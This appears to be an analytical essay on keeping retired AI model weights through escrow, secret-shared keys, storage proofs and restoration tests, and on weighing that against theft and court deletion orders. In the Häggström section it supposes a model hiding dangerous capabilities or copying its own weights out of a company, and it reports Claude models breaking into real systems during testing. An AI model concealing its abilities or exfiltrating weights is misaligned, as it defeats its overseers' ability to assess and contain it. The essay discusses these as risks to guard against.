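The developer of a retired AI model would be the depositor, but there is no obvious beneficiary, since most customers have moved on to a newer model. A national library, a university or a foundation could be the beneficiary.

Escrow differs from other ways of placing a copy outside the company mainly in who controls it:

| Arrangement | Who can delete the copy | Who can use the model |
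|---|---|---|
| Backup with a cloud provider | The developer, at any time, or the provider if the bills go unpaid | The developer |
| Escrow | Depends on the contract, but usually not the developer alone | Nobody, until a release condition is met |
| Donation to a museum | The museum | Anyone the museum admits, within the terms of the gift |
| Open publication | Nobody, once other people have downloaded it | Anyone |

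A cloud backup protects a model's weights from fire, but the developer can still have them deleted, because the provider follows its customer's orders. Sam Altman's idea of giving historians a hard drive with GPT-4 on it is closer to a donation, since the historians would hold the copy.

### The terms of an escrow contract

Iron Mountain, best known for storing paper records, used to be a large software escrow agent. Its standard contract from 2016 is included, with a price list, in the papers of Louisiana's Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget (2018), which was reviewing a software licence for the state's gambling regulator.

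Under this contract, the depositor must hand over whatever its separate agreement with the beneficiary requires and describe it on a form. If any of the material is encrypted, the depositor must supply the keys with it. Iron Mountain compares the deposit with the form by eye. It has no duty to check whether the deposit is complete or works unless somebody orders a test.

Neither the depositor nor the beneficiary can remove anything without the other's written consent. For a retired model, this would be the most valuable term in the contract, because a developer that changed its mind could not withdraw the weights on its own.

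A template from a British agent, Escrow London's *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template* (2020), sets out how a release works:

1. The beneficiary sends a sworn or notarized declaration that one of the agreed events has happened.
2. The agent forwards it to the depositor, which has ten business days to deny the claim or state that it has fixed the problem.
3. If the depositor doesn't object, the agent gives the beneficiary access within another ten business days.
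4. If the depositor objects, the agent keeps the deposit until the two sides agree or an arbitrator decides.

The agent doesn't investigate who is right, although a lawyer who works with Iron Mountain says in the company's *IDG research* that the parties sometimes assume it will. The same interview includes a warning to depositors that the code goes to the beneficiary by default if the agent can't reach the developer because the developer's contact details are out of date.

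Escrow London's list of release events includes insolvency, closing the business, and selling the rights to a buyer that doesn't offer similar protection within 60 days. The last event would suit an AI developer that might merge with another company. The buyer could either take over the promise to preserve the weights or lose exclusive control of them.

In 2016 Iron Mountain charged $2,575 to open an account, $2,000 a year to maintain it with one beneficiary, and $750 a year to keep a second copy elsewhere. At those prices, thirty years of custody with a second copy would cost about $85,000, not including any tests. A model is far larger than most source code and needs much tighter security, so the price would be higher, but probably still small compared with the cost of training.

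The contract protects the deposit least if the custodian withdraws. It runs for one year at a time, and after the first year Iron Mountain can end it with 60 days' notice. The depositor and beneficiary can then jointly name a new agent. If they don't do so within 60 days, Iron Mountain returns any physical deposit to the depositor and erases any electronic one.

If an AI developer collapsed and stopped answering letters, the custodian would erase the model unless the beneficiary had already obtained a release, because the beneficiary can't give joint instructions alone. Unpaid fees could end the contract even sooner, although the beneficiary may pay them itself. If Iron Mountain lost the deposit through ordinary carelessness, it would owe at most one year's fees. The contract gives no rights to anyone who hasn't signed it, so the model's former users couldn't sue to stop any of this.

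### What survives the developer

A storage proof shows that a developer had the files when it answered the challenge. If the developer goes bankrupt and the proofs stop, outsiders can't tell whether the files still exist. They may be on a disk that a liquidator is about to wipe and sell. If a custodian also held a copy, that copy would still exist, and the custodian could keep producing proofs.

Anthropic's promise to preserve weights is firm only for the company's lifetime, though it intends to look for a way to keep them after that. If it deposited the weights with an outside custodian now and paid the fees in advance, keeping them wouldn't depend on whether a failing company's managers had time to arrange it.

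Bankruptcy law could still interfere. The weights would be among a failed developer's most valuable property, and creditors would get more for them if the buyer knew that no other copies existed. Iron Mountain's contract refers to section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a customer with a licence to use intellectual property keep its rights when a bankrupt owner abandons the contract. A library that is only waiting for the custodian to release the weights has no such licence. The developer would probably have to grant it one, even if only to store the model, and it is uncertain how a court would treat such an unusual licence.

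The choice of beneficiary also matters more than it does for software. Under Iron Mountain's contract, the beneficiary can cancel on its own with 60 days' notice, which makes sense for a customer that has stopped using a program. A model's beneficiary should be an organisation that wants the model preserved, and naming two or three would guard against one losing interest. The terms of release could also be narrower than they are for software, requiring the agent to move the weights to another custodian and giving nobody permission to run them.

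With an outside custodian, the developer can also use the storage proofs that fail when the prover prepared the file itself. The developer prepares the file, keeps the secrets, and uses them to test the custodian. The public would have to trust that the two weren't colluding, but a custodian with a reputation and other clients has little to gain from covering up a loss.

### Software deposits that turn out to be incomplete

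Software escrow agents learned long ago that a deposit can sit safely in a vault for years and be useless when it comes out. They therefore sell tests. Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services FAQ* lists four levels, each of which has a rough equivalent for a model:

| Level | Test for software | Equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | List the files and look for build instructions | Check that every part of the model bundle is there |
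| 2. Compile | Build the program from the deposited code | Load the weights using the deposited inference code |
| 3. Comparison | Compare the result with the program the customer uses | Compare the files' hashes with those published while the model was in service |
| 4. Usability | Run the program and test its functions | Run the model and compare its answers with old ones |

For a model, hashing the files (the third test) is much easier than loading them (the second). Hashing takes a few hours on an ordinary computer, but loading a large model requires expensive chips.

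Iron Mountain states that more than 76% of the deposits it analysed were incomplete, that 92% needed further help from the developer to compile, and that 38% had no configuration or build instructions. Its 2009 press release put incomplete deposits at 66% and gave the same 92% figure. The company was selling the tests and didn't explain how it counted. It also verified only about half of its deposits, and customers may have ordered tests for the ones they were most worried about. These figures therefore don't show how common incomplete deposits are in general.

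The underlying problem is plausible, though. A developer's own machines already have the right tools installed, so nobody there notices when one is missing from the deposit. An AI developer could just as easily forget a small library that its inference code needs.

The remedy is to rebuild the program somewhere else. Escode, which took over Iron Mountain's escrow business, describes its current service in *Software Escrow Testing & Verification*. A consultant watches the developer rebuild the application, writes down each step, and adds this guide to the deposit. In a more demanding version, the customer's staff do the rebuilding. For a model that someone may want to run in 2050, a guide that outsiders have successfully followed would be more useful than intact files with no explanation.

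A failed test can be more serious for weights than for software. If a software deposit lacks a build script, the developer can usually supply one, and in the worst case programmers can rewrite the software, but nobody can rewrite lost weights. Weights do need less repeated testing, because a retired model never changes, while a software deposit soon becomes outdated as new versions are released. One thorough test at the time of deposit would settle whether the bundle is complete, and later checks could concentrate on whether the files are intact and whether suitable hardware still exists.

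### Domain names: escrow as a condition of doing business

ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, can require registrars, the companies that sell domain names to the public, to use escrow because it accredits them. If a registrar collapsed and its records disappeared, thousands of customers might struggle to prove which names were theirs.

ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow Specifications 2024* (2024) requires every registrar to deposit its records at least once a week, and larger registrars to add an update on each of the other days. Each deposit comes with SHA-256 hashes. The escrow agent recomputes them, checks every record against the required format, and rejects the whole deposit if a single record contains an error. It then has 24 hours to tell ICANN whether the deposit was valid, faulty or missing.

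ICANN supplies an agent free of charge. A registrar can pay for a different one, provided the two share no owners, managers or staff. ICANN can audit any agent's systems, and an agent must hand over the records within 24 hours of a signed request.

Similar rules apply to registries, which keep the master list of domain names under an ending such as .org. A draft of those rules, ICANN's *Data Escrow Requirements* (2009), made ICANN a beneficiary of each registry's escrow contract. Under a clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Formation of deposits*, the registry pays for a release. ICANN (2007) also described a routine that would suit secret weights. The escrow agent decrypts each deposit, confirms that it came from the registry, then destroys the decrypted copy so that the agent can't look at the data again.

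An AI escrow scheme could borrow most of this. *Registry Data Escrow Specification* (Lozano, 2020) describes a technical format designed to carry other things as well as domain records. But no body comparable to ICANN can make an AI developer deposit anything, whereas a registrar that refuses to make deposits breaches the agreement that lets it sell names. ICANN can also arrange for another registrar to take over the customers, while few organisations could take over a large AI model.

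The checks would also be less informative for weights than for domain records. An agent can see that a record has no owner's name, but a damaged weight is still a valid number, so only the hash would reveal the change. Finally, domain escrow is meant to keep the latest list, and the agents a registrar pays for must destroy deposits after a year unless the registrar agrees to a longer period.

### Microbes: thirty years of storage, with tests

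Patent law has a closer precedent. An inventor who wants a patent has to describe the invention well enough for others to reproduce it, but a written description can't do that for a newly discovered bacterium. Under the Budapest Treaty of 1977, the inventor instead deposits a living sample with a recognised collection, and every member country accepts that one deposit.

The treaty's regulations, published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, deal with nearly every weakness in Iron Mountain's contract:

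- The depositor promises not to withdraw the sample during the storage period, which lasts at least 30 years and at least five years after the latest request for a sample.
- The storage fee covers the whole period, so the deposit can't lapse because somebody forgot a bill in year twelve.
- The depositor supplies instructions for growing, storing and testing the organism.
- The collection tests whether the sample is still alive when it arrives, at reasonable intervals afterwards, and whenever the depositor asks. It records the result in a dated statement.
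- If the collection stops doing its job, the government or international body that vouched for it has to have the samples moved to another collection, as far as possible.

A treaty for model weights could copy these rules almost word for word, replacing the viability test with a restoration test. That test would cost much more than growing bacteria, and the custodian would need access to the unencrypted weights, so "reasonable intervals" might mean every few years.

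The microbe system is weaker on identity. According to *The Budapest Treaty*, a 1998 code of practice on the website of Belgium's science policy office (BELSPO), collections check that a sample is alive and pure but don't check its identity extensively. The code recommends that staff tell the depositor if they notice that an organism doesn't fit its description. So a collection could keep the wrong microbe alive for thirty years. If a sample dies, the depositor can send a replacement with a signed statement that it is the same organism. For model weights, a hash would be better than a signed statement because it would show whether the replacement file was identical to the original. But a depositor that had gone out of business could not send a replacement.

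Inventors accept the treaty's rules because they want a patent, but AI developers would get nothing comparable for depositing weights. The treaty also forbids collections from telling the public whether they hold a particular organism. That protects inventors, but it would defeat the purpose of a deposit meant to reassure outsiders.

### AlexNet and the limits of museums

AlexNet, an image-recognition program, persuaded many AI researchers in 2012 that neural networks worked. In *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, Hsu (2025) explains how the Computer History Museum in California came to publish AlexNet's source code in March 2025.

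In 2020, Hsu, a curator at the museum, wrote to Alex Krizhevsky, one of the program's three creators. Google owned the rights because it had bought the creators' company, and the museum spent five years working with a team there to negotiate the release. The team also helped establish which version to publish. Many versions of AlexNet had existed, and some of the public code with that name had been recreated based on the AlexNet paper.

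This was close to the best case for a museum, because the creators were alive and helpful, the owner was willing, and the code had long since lost its commercial value. It still took five years and was possible only because someone had kept the files without having promised to. A hash published in 2012 would have made the right version much easier to identify.

Hsu describes the release of source code, not trained weights, and the museum could give that code to everyone. A museum that accepted a closed model would instead have to restrict access to it and protect it from theft for decades. It would also need an agreement about when, if ever, visitors could use the model, which would make the donation a kind of escrow.

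### Encrypted deposits and shared keys

Encryption lets a custodian store a model without being able to use it. But if only the developer has the key, the deposit becomes worthless when the developer loses the key or closes down. Giving the custodian a copy reduces that risk, but the encryption then protects the weights only from outside thieves, since the custodian can decrypt them.

Secret sharing solves this by dividing the key among several custodians. In a 3-of-5 scheme, any three of the five can rebuild the key, while any two together learn nothing about it. The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that it takes three points to fix a quadratic curve. Here is an example with small numbers, in which all results are remainders after division by 11:

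1. The secret is 7. The developer picks two random numbers, 3 and 2, and forms the curve f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x². The secret is the curve's value at zero.
2. Custodians 1 to 5 receive f(1) to f(5), which are 1, 10, 1, 7 and 6.
3. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 later combine their shares: f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 3 − 30 + 1 = −26. Adding 33, a multiple of 11, gives 7.

Any other three custodians can do the same with different multipliers. If only custodians 1 and 2 conspire, each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one curve through their two points, so they can't rule out any secret. A real key is a 256-bit number, and each share is about as long as the key.

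The scheme also protects against loss. If each custodian had an independent 10% chance of losing its share over thirty years, the chance of losing the key would be about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single keeper. The developer can also spread the encrypted file among the custodians, using an erasure code that lets any three of them rebuild it.

Some custodians will drop out over several decades. The others can add a new random curve whose value at zero is zero, which replaces all the shares but leaves the key unchanged. The old shares won't combine with the new ones, so a share that a former custodian forgot to destroy does little harm, provided that most of the others have destroyed their old shares.

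But encryption prevents the custodian from checking what it has, because properly encrypted data look like random bits to anyone without the key. If a developer handed over five terabytes of random numbers, whether through fraud or a failed script, the custodian could store them and pass every storage proof. It also couldn't detect that a deposit had been encrypted with the wrong key. For this reason, Iron Mountain's contract requires the key to accompany an encrypted deposit, and ICANN's agents decrypt what they receive.

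An auditor can close the gap with a test on the day of deposit:

1. The auditor hashes the unencrypted bundle on the developer's premises and compares the result with the hash published while the model was in service.
2. The developer encrypts the bundle and sends out the file and the shares of the key.
3. Three custodians bring their shares to an isolated machine, rebuild the key and decrypt the file they received.
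4. The auditor hashes the result, checks that it matches, and sees that the machine is wiped.

After that, each custodian only has to check that its encrypted data haven't changed. The test covers just three of the five shares, but some versions of secret sharing let every custodian confirm that its share fits the rest. Repeating the test every few years would show that the custodians can still find their shares and work together. However, each test briefly puts the whole key in one place, which is a reason not to repeat it too often.

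### Stewards who would keep models running

Some critics of retirement want an outside organisation to do more than store the weights. In *On Deprecations*, Tessera and Janus (2025) make this case on behalf of Anima Labs, a research group that studies language models and opposes current retirement practice. They assume that developers will preserve the weights, but object that the public loses access and that being able to bring a model back is not the same as doing it.

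One proposal is to hand retired models to a non-profit foundation, or to a team inside the company that specialises in models with few users. Its supporters regard this work as essentially a public good, outside the focus of a profit-making company. A foundation would do nothing else, and could both host the models and take over legal responsibility for what they write. Representatives of Anima Labs and Upward Spiral have publicly offered to help set up such a foundation.

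Stewardship of this kind would produce better evidence than a sealed deposit, because people can see that a model exists when it answers them, but it would also cost far more. Anthropic says it retires models because serving many of them is costly and complex, and a foundation would face the same costs with less money. Tessera and Janus reply that an old model needs less hardware as demand for it falls, and that customers could pay in advance for dedicated capacity. That may work for a popular model, but it is less convincing for one that a dozen people want to use, since serving even one user takes enough chips to hold the entire model.

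Those costs are no reason to avoid a sealed deposit, which needs no chips between tests. Yet no developer appears to have made one, or to have explained publicly why not. The most likely reason is that every additional copy increases the risk of theft. Weights also reveal a good deal about a model's design, which its successors may share. A developer that gives up sole control can't easily get it back, and most of the benefit goes to historians, researchers and former users. A cautious company has good reason to prefer a storage proof, which creates no new copy and leaves the developer in control, even though the proofs will stop if the company shuts down.

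Tessera and Janus also address the worry that old models become easier to manipulate into producing harmful or embarrassing text as people find new tricks. They answer that anyone who wants such text can already get it from open models with their safeguards removed. This reply is fair for older models but weaker for a recently retired model that is more capable than any open model.

Several companies now sell escrow for AI. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow* lists foundation models and their weights among the things a deposit can cover. The intended customers are businesses that depend on an AI supplier and fear that the supplier will fail or withdraw a service. They can ask a small supplier to deposit a model that the supplier has fine-tuned. But if the supplier's product runs on Claude or GPT, the supplier doesn't have the weights and can deposit only its own prompts, code and data. No escrow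 company appears to have announced that it holds the weights of a leading closed model.

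## Theft, danger and deletion orders

Keeping more copies of a model makes it less likely that all of them will fail, but more likely that at least one will be stolen. Suppose, for illustration, that each site storing a copy has a 0.1% chance of theft per year. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one theft would be about 3% with one site and about 14% with five independent ones. This risk is a reason to limit the number of copies, and for some models it might be a reason to keep none.

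### Häggström's objection

Häggström thinks there is a considerable case for keeping old weights, but argues that Anthropic shouldn't have promised to do so unconditionally:

1. Tests before release can't rule out dangerous capabilities. A capable model might hide what it can do, and people have often discovered new abilities months after a model's release.
2. A developer might therefore learn that a model already in service is extremely dangerous, for example because it can help to build biological weapons or improve itself.
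3. The developer would then have to shut the model down quickly.
4. If it kept the weights, an outsider could steal them, or the model or a related one could copy them out of the company.
5. If the danger is severe enough, running that risk is unacceptably reckless.
6. The developer should then break its promise, and if such a situation is plausible enough, it should never have made the promise.

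It is less far-fetched that a model could copy weights out of a company than it was when Häggström wrote in 2025. Anthropic confirmed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that Claude models had broken into real computer systems on three occasions. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had given them internet access. Breaking into a poorly defended system is much easier than taking terabytes from a guarded archive, but it requires some of the same skills.

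The fifth step is more doubtful for most retired models. A developer that retires a model for lack of demand usually already has a more capable one running on connected servers, which is a better target for thieves. Destroying the old model also achieves little once anyone can download an equally capable open one. The objection is much stronger when a developer withdraws a model in an emergency and few other models can match it.

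Even if a model is dangerous, its developer could move the weights offline instead of deleting them. A reader of Häggström's essay suggested keeping them in a maximum-security facility with no network connection, where researchers could study why the model was dangerous, perhaps with a fixed date for permanent deletion. Smallpox is a precedent, since two high-security laboratories still hold the virus. An insider could still smuggle out a disk, so someone would have to weigh what researchers might learn against the remaining risk. A developer that promised unconditionally to preserve the weights would be making that decision before anyone knew what the model could do.

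*Model weight preservation* finds Häggström's concern "fairly compelling". It considers the reply that an ironclad promise might help people make deals with misaligned AI systems, and answers that nobody would believe an absolute promise and that one with safety exceptions would be more credible. This seems right, and Anthropic's later wording, which makes an exception for "extreme cases", moves in that direction. But an exception makes the promise harder to verify, because a developer that has lost a model can claim to have deleted it for safety.

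### How well developers protect their weights

In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarizes:

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers |
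| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND judged that robust protection against states was not yet possible and would require help from national security agencies. Two years later, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still calls such protection one of the hardest problems in AI security. It adds that thieves could strip out a model's safeguards and distribute the altered model.

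The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It described security as uneven across the industry and said some improvements, such as securing hardware supply chains, would probably take years.

In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterised the assessments and said RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. But in its August 2026 risk report, the company had said its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders, or state hackers using previously unknown flaws.

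A developer's partners can also have security weaknesses. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw to access models outside their assigned work, including the powerful Mythos Preview. This remained possible for several weeks, until Anthropic received an outside tip. Nobody took any weights, but the incident shows that each additional organisation that handles a model adds people and systems to monitor.

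Retired models are easier to protect than current ones. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, says developers would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their supply chains and restrict employees' access (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These measures could slow work on new models. But nobody is improving a retired model and hardly anyone needs to open its files, so a developer could put it behind level 4 or 5 defences long before doing the same for its newest one.

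### Whether storage proofs are safer than escrow

Supporters of storage proofs argue that the proofs are strictly safer than escrow because they create no new copy of the weights. Escrow also requires guarding another building and vetting another staff.

However, a machine has to read the stored file to answer a challenge. If a developer would otherwise keep its archive offline, connecting it to the internet for monthly proofs could add more risk than depositing an encrypted copy with a custodian. Dividing the key among several custodians would further reduce the risk of escrow, since a thief would need both the encrypted file and enough shares of the key.

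The developer can avoid most of this problem by carrying the challenges to the archive. In the keyed-hash test, an auditor prepares the keys and answers in advance, and each key or answer is only 64 characters long. An employee could take a key into an isolated room on paper, use it to hash the file on the machine there, and bring the answer out on paper.

A Merkle audit of 460 blocks produces about 2.3 megabytes of data, which is too much to copy by hand. The developer could send it through a one-way link that physically can't carry anything into the archive. If the equipment also limited the link to 2.3 megabytes a month, leaking a two-terabyte model through it would take more than 70,000 years.

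These arrangements are slow, but the deadline for a response could be several days, because extra time doesn't help a developer that has deleted its only copy. Tests that use response times to show that copies are in different places are an exception, because they require fast, connected storage.

The developer could also answer challenges from an encrypted copy on a connected machine and keep the key offline. A thief who broke in would get only the encrypted file, but the proofs wouldn't show that the key still works. With any of these methods, a storage proof probably adds less risk than escrow, but unlike escrow, it can't save the model if the developer's own copies fail.

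### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to destroy models built with improperly obtained data. One was Everalbum, which ran a photo app called Ever and developed face recognition technology. The FTC's 2021 *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" using biometric information from the app's users.

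Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called this an "important course correction", according to Harvard's JOLT Digest. Earlier settlements had cost Google $170 million and Facebook $5 billion but let them keep the algorithms.

In 2022 the FTC used the same remedy against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, after accusing them of collecting children's data through a weight-loss app without parental permission. The law review site Jotwell lists later orders against Ring, Edmodo, Rite Aid and Avast, but notes that model deletion has rarely come up in lawsuits between private parties. None of these companies was a leading AI developer, and no regulator or court appears to have ordered the destruction of a large language model.

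*Disgorgement & Destruction* (Roberts, 2026) examines the New York Times's attempt to obtain such an order in its copyright suit against OpenAI. *Ordering Model Deletion* (Wilf-Townsend, 2024) argues that the remedy would probably be disproportionate in that case. If the Everalbum order's phrase "in whole or in part" were applied to a large language model, it could require deletion of the entire model because of a tiny fraction of its training data, and might also cover later models built from that model.

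A settlement can require a company to destroy data without requiring it to destroy the models trained on that data. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement requires it to destroy its original copies of pirated works within 30 days of final judgment. Deleting training data doesn't remove its influence from the weights, as the NALSAR Tech Law Forum, an Indian law school's blog, notes. Anthropic could therefore comply with such a term and still keep every model it has promised to preserve.

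### Orders to keep evidence

A lawsuit can also stop a company from deleting data. In May 2025, the court hearing the copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep records of ChatGPT's responses that it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that the court refused within days to reconsider the order, but in October approved an agreement that ended the duty to keep new records as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the records it had already set aside.

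The order covered responses, not weights. But if a case depends on whether a model memorised newspaper articles, the weights are evidence too, and a court could require a company to keep the model for years before ordering its destruction.

The Everalbum order made an exception for this kind of conflict. The company could keep anything that another legal duty required, including evidence for pending litigation, if it told the FTC in detail what it was keeping and which duty applied. Once that duty ended, the company had 30 days to confirm under oath that it had destroyed the material.

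A court order to preserve a model's weights gives outsiders some assurance while it lasts, because destroying evidence carries legal penalties. But it doesn't prevent accidental loss, and the company may be free to delete the weights after the case ends.

### Why nobody can prove a deletion remotely

A storage proof works because a developer that has the file can answer questions that a developer without it can't. Deletion offers no such advantage:

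1. Imagine two developers. One has destroyed every copy of a model, while the other has secretly kept a copy on a disk in a safe.
2. Suppose the honest developer sends some set of messages to prove the deletion. It must be able to produce them without the weights.
3. The dishonest developer can produce the same messages, because having an extra file doesn't stop it from doing anything the honest one can do.
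4. So no exchange of messages can distinguish the two.

Failing a storage test doesn't prove deletion either, since a developer can simply refuse to answer.

A visitor can confirm that a disk has been destroyed by watching a technician shred it. A verifier can also confirm remotely that a disk no longer holds a model, by filling its entire capacity with fresh random data, which leaves no room for the weights, and then demanding a storage proof for those data. Neither method rules out copies on other disks, and nobody can list every disk in the world.

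Secure hardware could provide better evidence of deletion if the weights had never existed outside it. The chips could then destroy the only decryption key and sign a statement that they had done so. This would still require trust in the manufacturer, and it would not help with models that engineers have spent years copying between ordinary servers.

Regulators rely on oaths and penalties. Everalbum had to confirm the destruction of its models in writing under penalty of perjury, and the FTC could demand records and interview willing employees. The order didn't require a technical test. If a supposedly deleted model later turned up, a hash published while it was in service would prove which model it was and that the company's statement was false.

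### What an honest exception would look like

A developer that preserves its models except in extreme cases could publish a dated notice whenever it uses the exception. The notice would give:

- the exact model and its published hash,
- the reason, with the case number if a court or regulator ordered the deletion,
- whether the developer is destroying every copy or moving the model offline,
- the date when storage proofs will stop and, if the stop is temporary, when they will resume.

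Before deleting any weights, the developer should also answer one last storage challenge, based on a random number published that day. This would show that it still had the file when it decided to delete it, so it couldn't be using the deletion notice to hide an earlier accidental loss. A sampled proof is quick, so there would usually be time for one even in an emergency.

| What outsiders see | What they can conclude |
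|---|---|
| A valid storage proof | The file still exists. |
| A notice with a final proof, then no more proofs | The developer had the file and chose to stop. It may or may not have destroyed every copy. |
| A notice without a final proof | The developer may be telling the truth, or may have lost the file earlier. |
| No proof and no notice | Something has gone wrong, though it may be only a technical fault. |

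The public could check a legal reason for deleting a model's weights against court records, but would usually have to take a safety reason on trust. An outside safety institute that had tested the model could confirm that the danger was real without publishing the details.

If a developer announced that a model was exceptionally dangerous, thieves would also learn which one to steal. To avoid this, the developer could write the full notice at once but publish only a salted hash of it, along with a statement that proofs for one of its models might stop. It would release the text once the weights were offline or destroyed, and the hash would then prove that the explanation was written before the missed proof. A court's secrecy order might delay the release further, but the developer could still publish the hash if the order allowed it.

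## What running an old model again shows that a hash cannot

A developer can pass every storage test and then discover that it can't run the model, because the bundle lacks a small software library or the code needs a chip nobody makes any more. A restoration test would reveal this. In this test, the developer loads and runs a retired model, and an outsider compares its replies with reference outputs recorded while the model was in service.

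Watching a model load and answer questions shows that it was complete and working that day, but it could still be lost later, for example in a fire.

### The steps of a restoration test

| Step | Problems it can reveal |
|---|---|
| 1. A public random number picks one of the retired models. | The developer looks after a few famous models and neglects the rest. |
| 2. The developer fetches the model bundle from its archive before a deadline. | Copies are misplaced or unreadable, the decryption key is lost, or nobody remembers the procedure. |
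| 3. An auditor hashes every file as the machine loads it. | The weights are damaged, or belong to a different snapshot. |
| 4. Staff start the model using only files from the bundle. | The tokenizer or a library is missing, or the code doesn't run on any available chip. |
| 5. The model answers old prompts and new ones. | The developer is replaying stored replies. |
| 6. The auditor compares the replies with the reference outputs. | The settings or the code are subtly wrong, or this is another model. |

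If the developer could choose the model, it would pick one that its staff had looked after. The randomness beacons used to select blocks for storage proofs can select the model instead. The developer should fetch the archived copy even if another copy is still running, because the auditor wants to test the archive.

The deadline has to leave time to find the files and free some chips, so two weeks might be reasonable. A deadline that short also makes cheating harder, because a developer that had only just discovered the weights were lost would struggle to train a convincing substitute in time, though one that had known for a year could have a substitute ready.

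The machine should start with empty disks and no network connection. Otherwise it might already hold a tool that is missing from the bundle, as happens in software escrow, or it could pass the auditor's questions to a different model. If the machine holds only the bundle and basic system software, the replies must come from files the auditor has hashed. Secure hardware can give similar assurance by attesting to which file it loaded.

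The auditor can compare the model's replies to old prompts with its original replies, but the developer may have seen those prompts. A new prompt that the auditor writes during the test proves that the model is generating its replies, but the auditor has no earlier reply to compare. The most useful prompts are ones that the auditor sent from an ordinary account while the model was in service and has kept secret since.

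A developer that tries to run an old model and fails may still be able to save it. If a library is missing in 2027, the engineers who wrote it probably still work nearby and can replace it, but by 2050 they may be impossible to find.

### Why the same weights give different replies

A language model usually picks each token at random from the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is, and at zero the model always takes the likeliest token. A model at temperature zero should therefore give the same reply to the same prompt every time.

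*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The replies all had the same first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. The most common reply appeared only 78 times, so two replies chosen at random would have matched less than 8% of the time.

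The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. The order of the additions therefore affects the result. A server processes several users' requests together, and the order of its additions depends on the number of requests, so a reply can depend on how busy the server was. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the reply follows from that token.

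Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that they run in the same order however many requests arrive together, and all 1,000 replies were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports reducing the average slowdown to about 34%. SGLang also lets users set a random seed for each request, which makes replies repeatable at temperatures above zero.

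That would help only if a model restored in 2040 ran on the same chips and software as before. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a different chip or software version may give a different result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or generation of GPUs can significantly alter a model's responses. The effect is largest in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because an early rounding difference can change all the reasoning that follows.

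Faulty software can change a model's behaviour much more than rounding does. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that made Claude's replies worse in August and September 2025:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. At the worst hour, this affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- A wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions.
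- A fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip, sometimes removed the likeliest token from consideration.

The company attributed the decline entirely to these bugs, so the weights were fine throughout. Its usual evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A restoration test that only checked whether an old model still got its usual benchmark score could miss the same kind of fault.

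Restoring an old model could expose hidden faults like the one in the compiler. Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024, and it happened to hide the compiler fault as well. The fault appeared when they removed the workaround in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause. An old model's code may contain many such workarounds, and someone updating it for new chips might delete one without knowing what it was for.

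### What to record while a model is in service

Good reference outputs need more than the text of some conversations. A useful record includes:

- the full prompt, including any standing instructions,
- the temperature, the random seed and the other settings,
- the reply, saved as tokens,
- the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens,
- the date, the exact snapshot and the kind of chip.

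The date and snapshot matter because services often change without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case, the provider confirmed in its change log that it had started redirecting requests for an old Mistral model to an entirely different one.

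Saved replies can also reflect a bug in the service that produced them. Anthropic believes the compiler bug affected some requests to Claude Opus 3 before engineers reversed the change on 12 September 2025. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's incident log from the time, also lists that model. Replies saved from Anthropic's own service in the weeks before the reversal could therefore make a perfectly restored Opus 3 look wrong. The bug didn't affect Amazon's or Google's platforms, so replies saved there would be a safer reference. A careful collector would take samples on several dates and from more than one platform.

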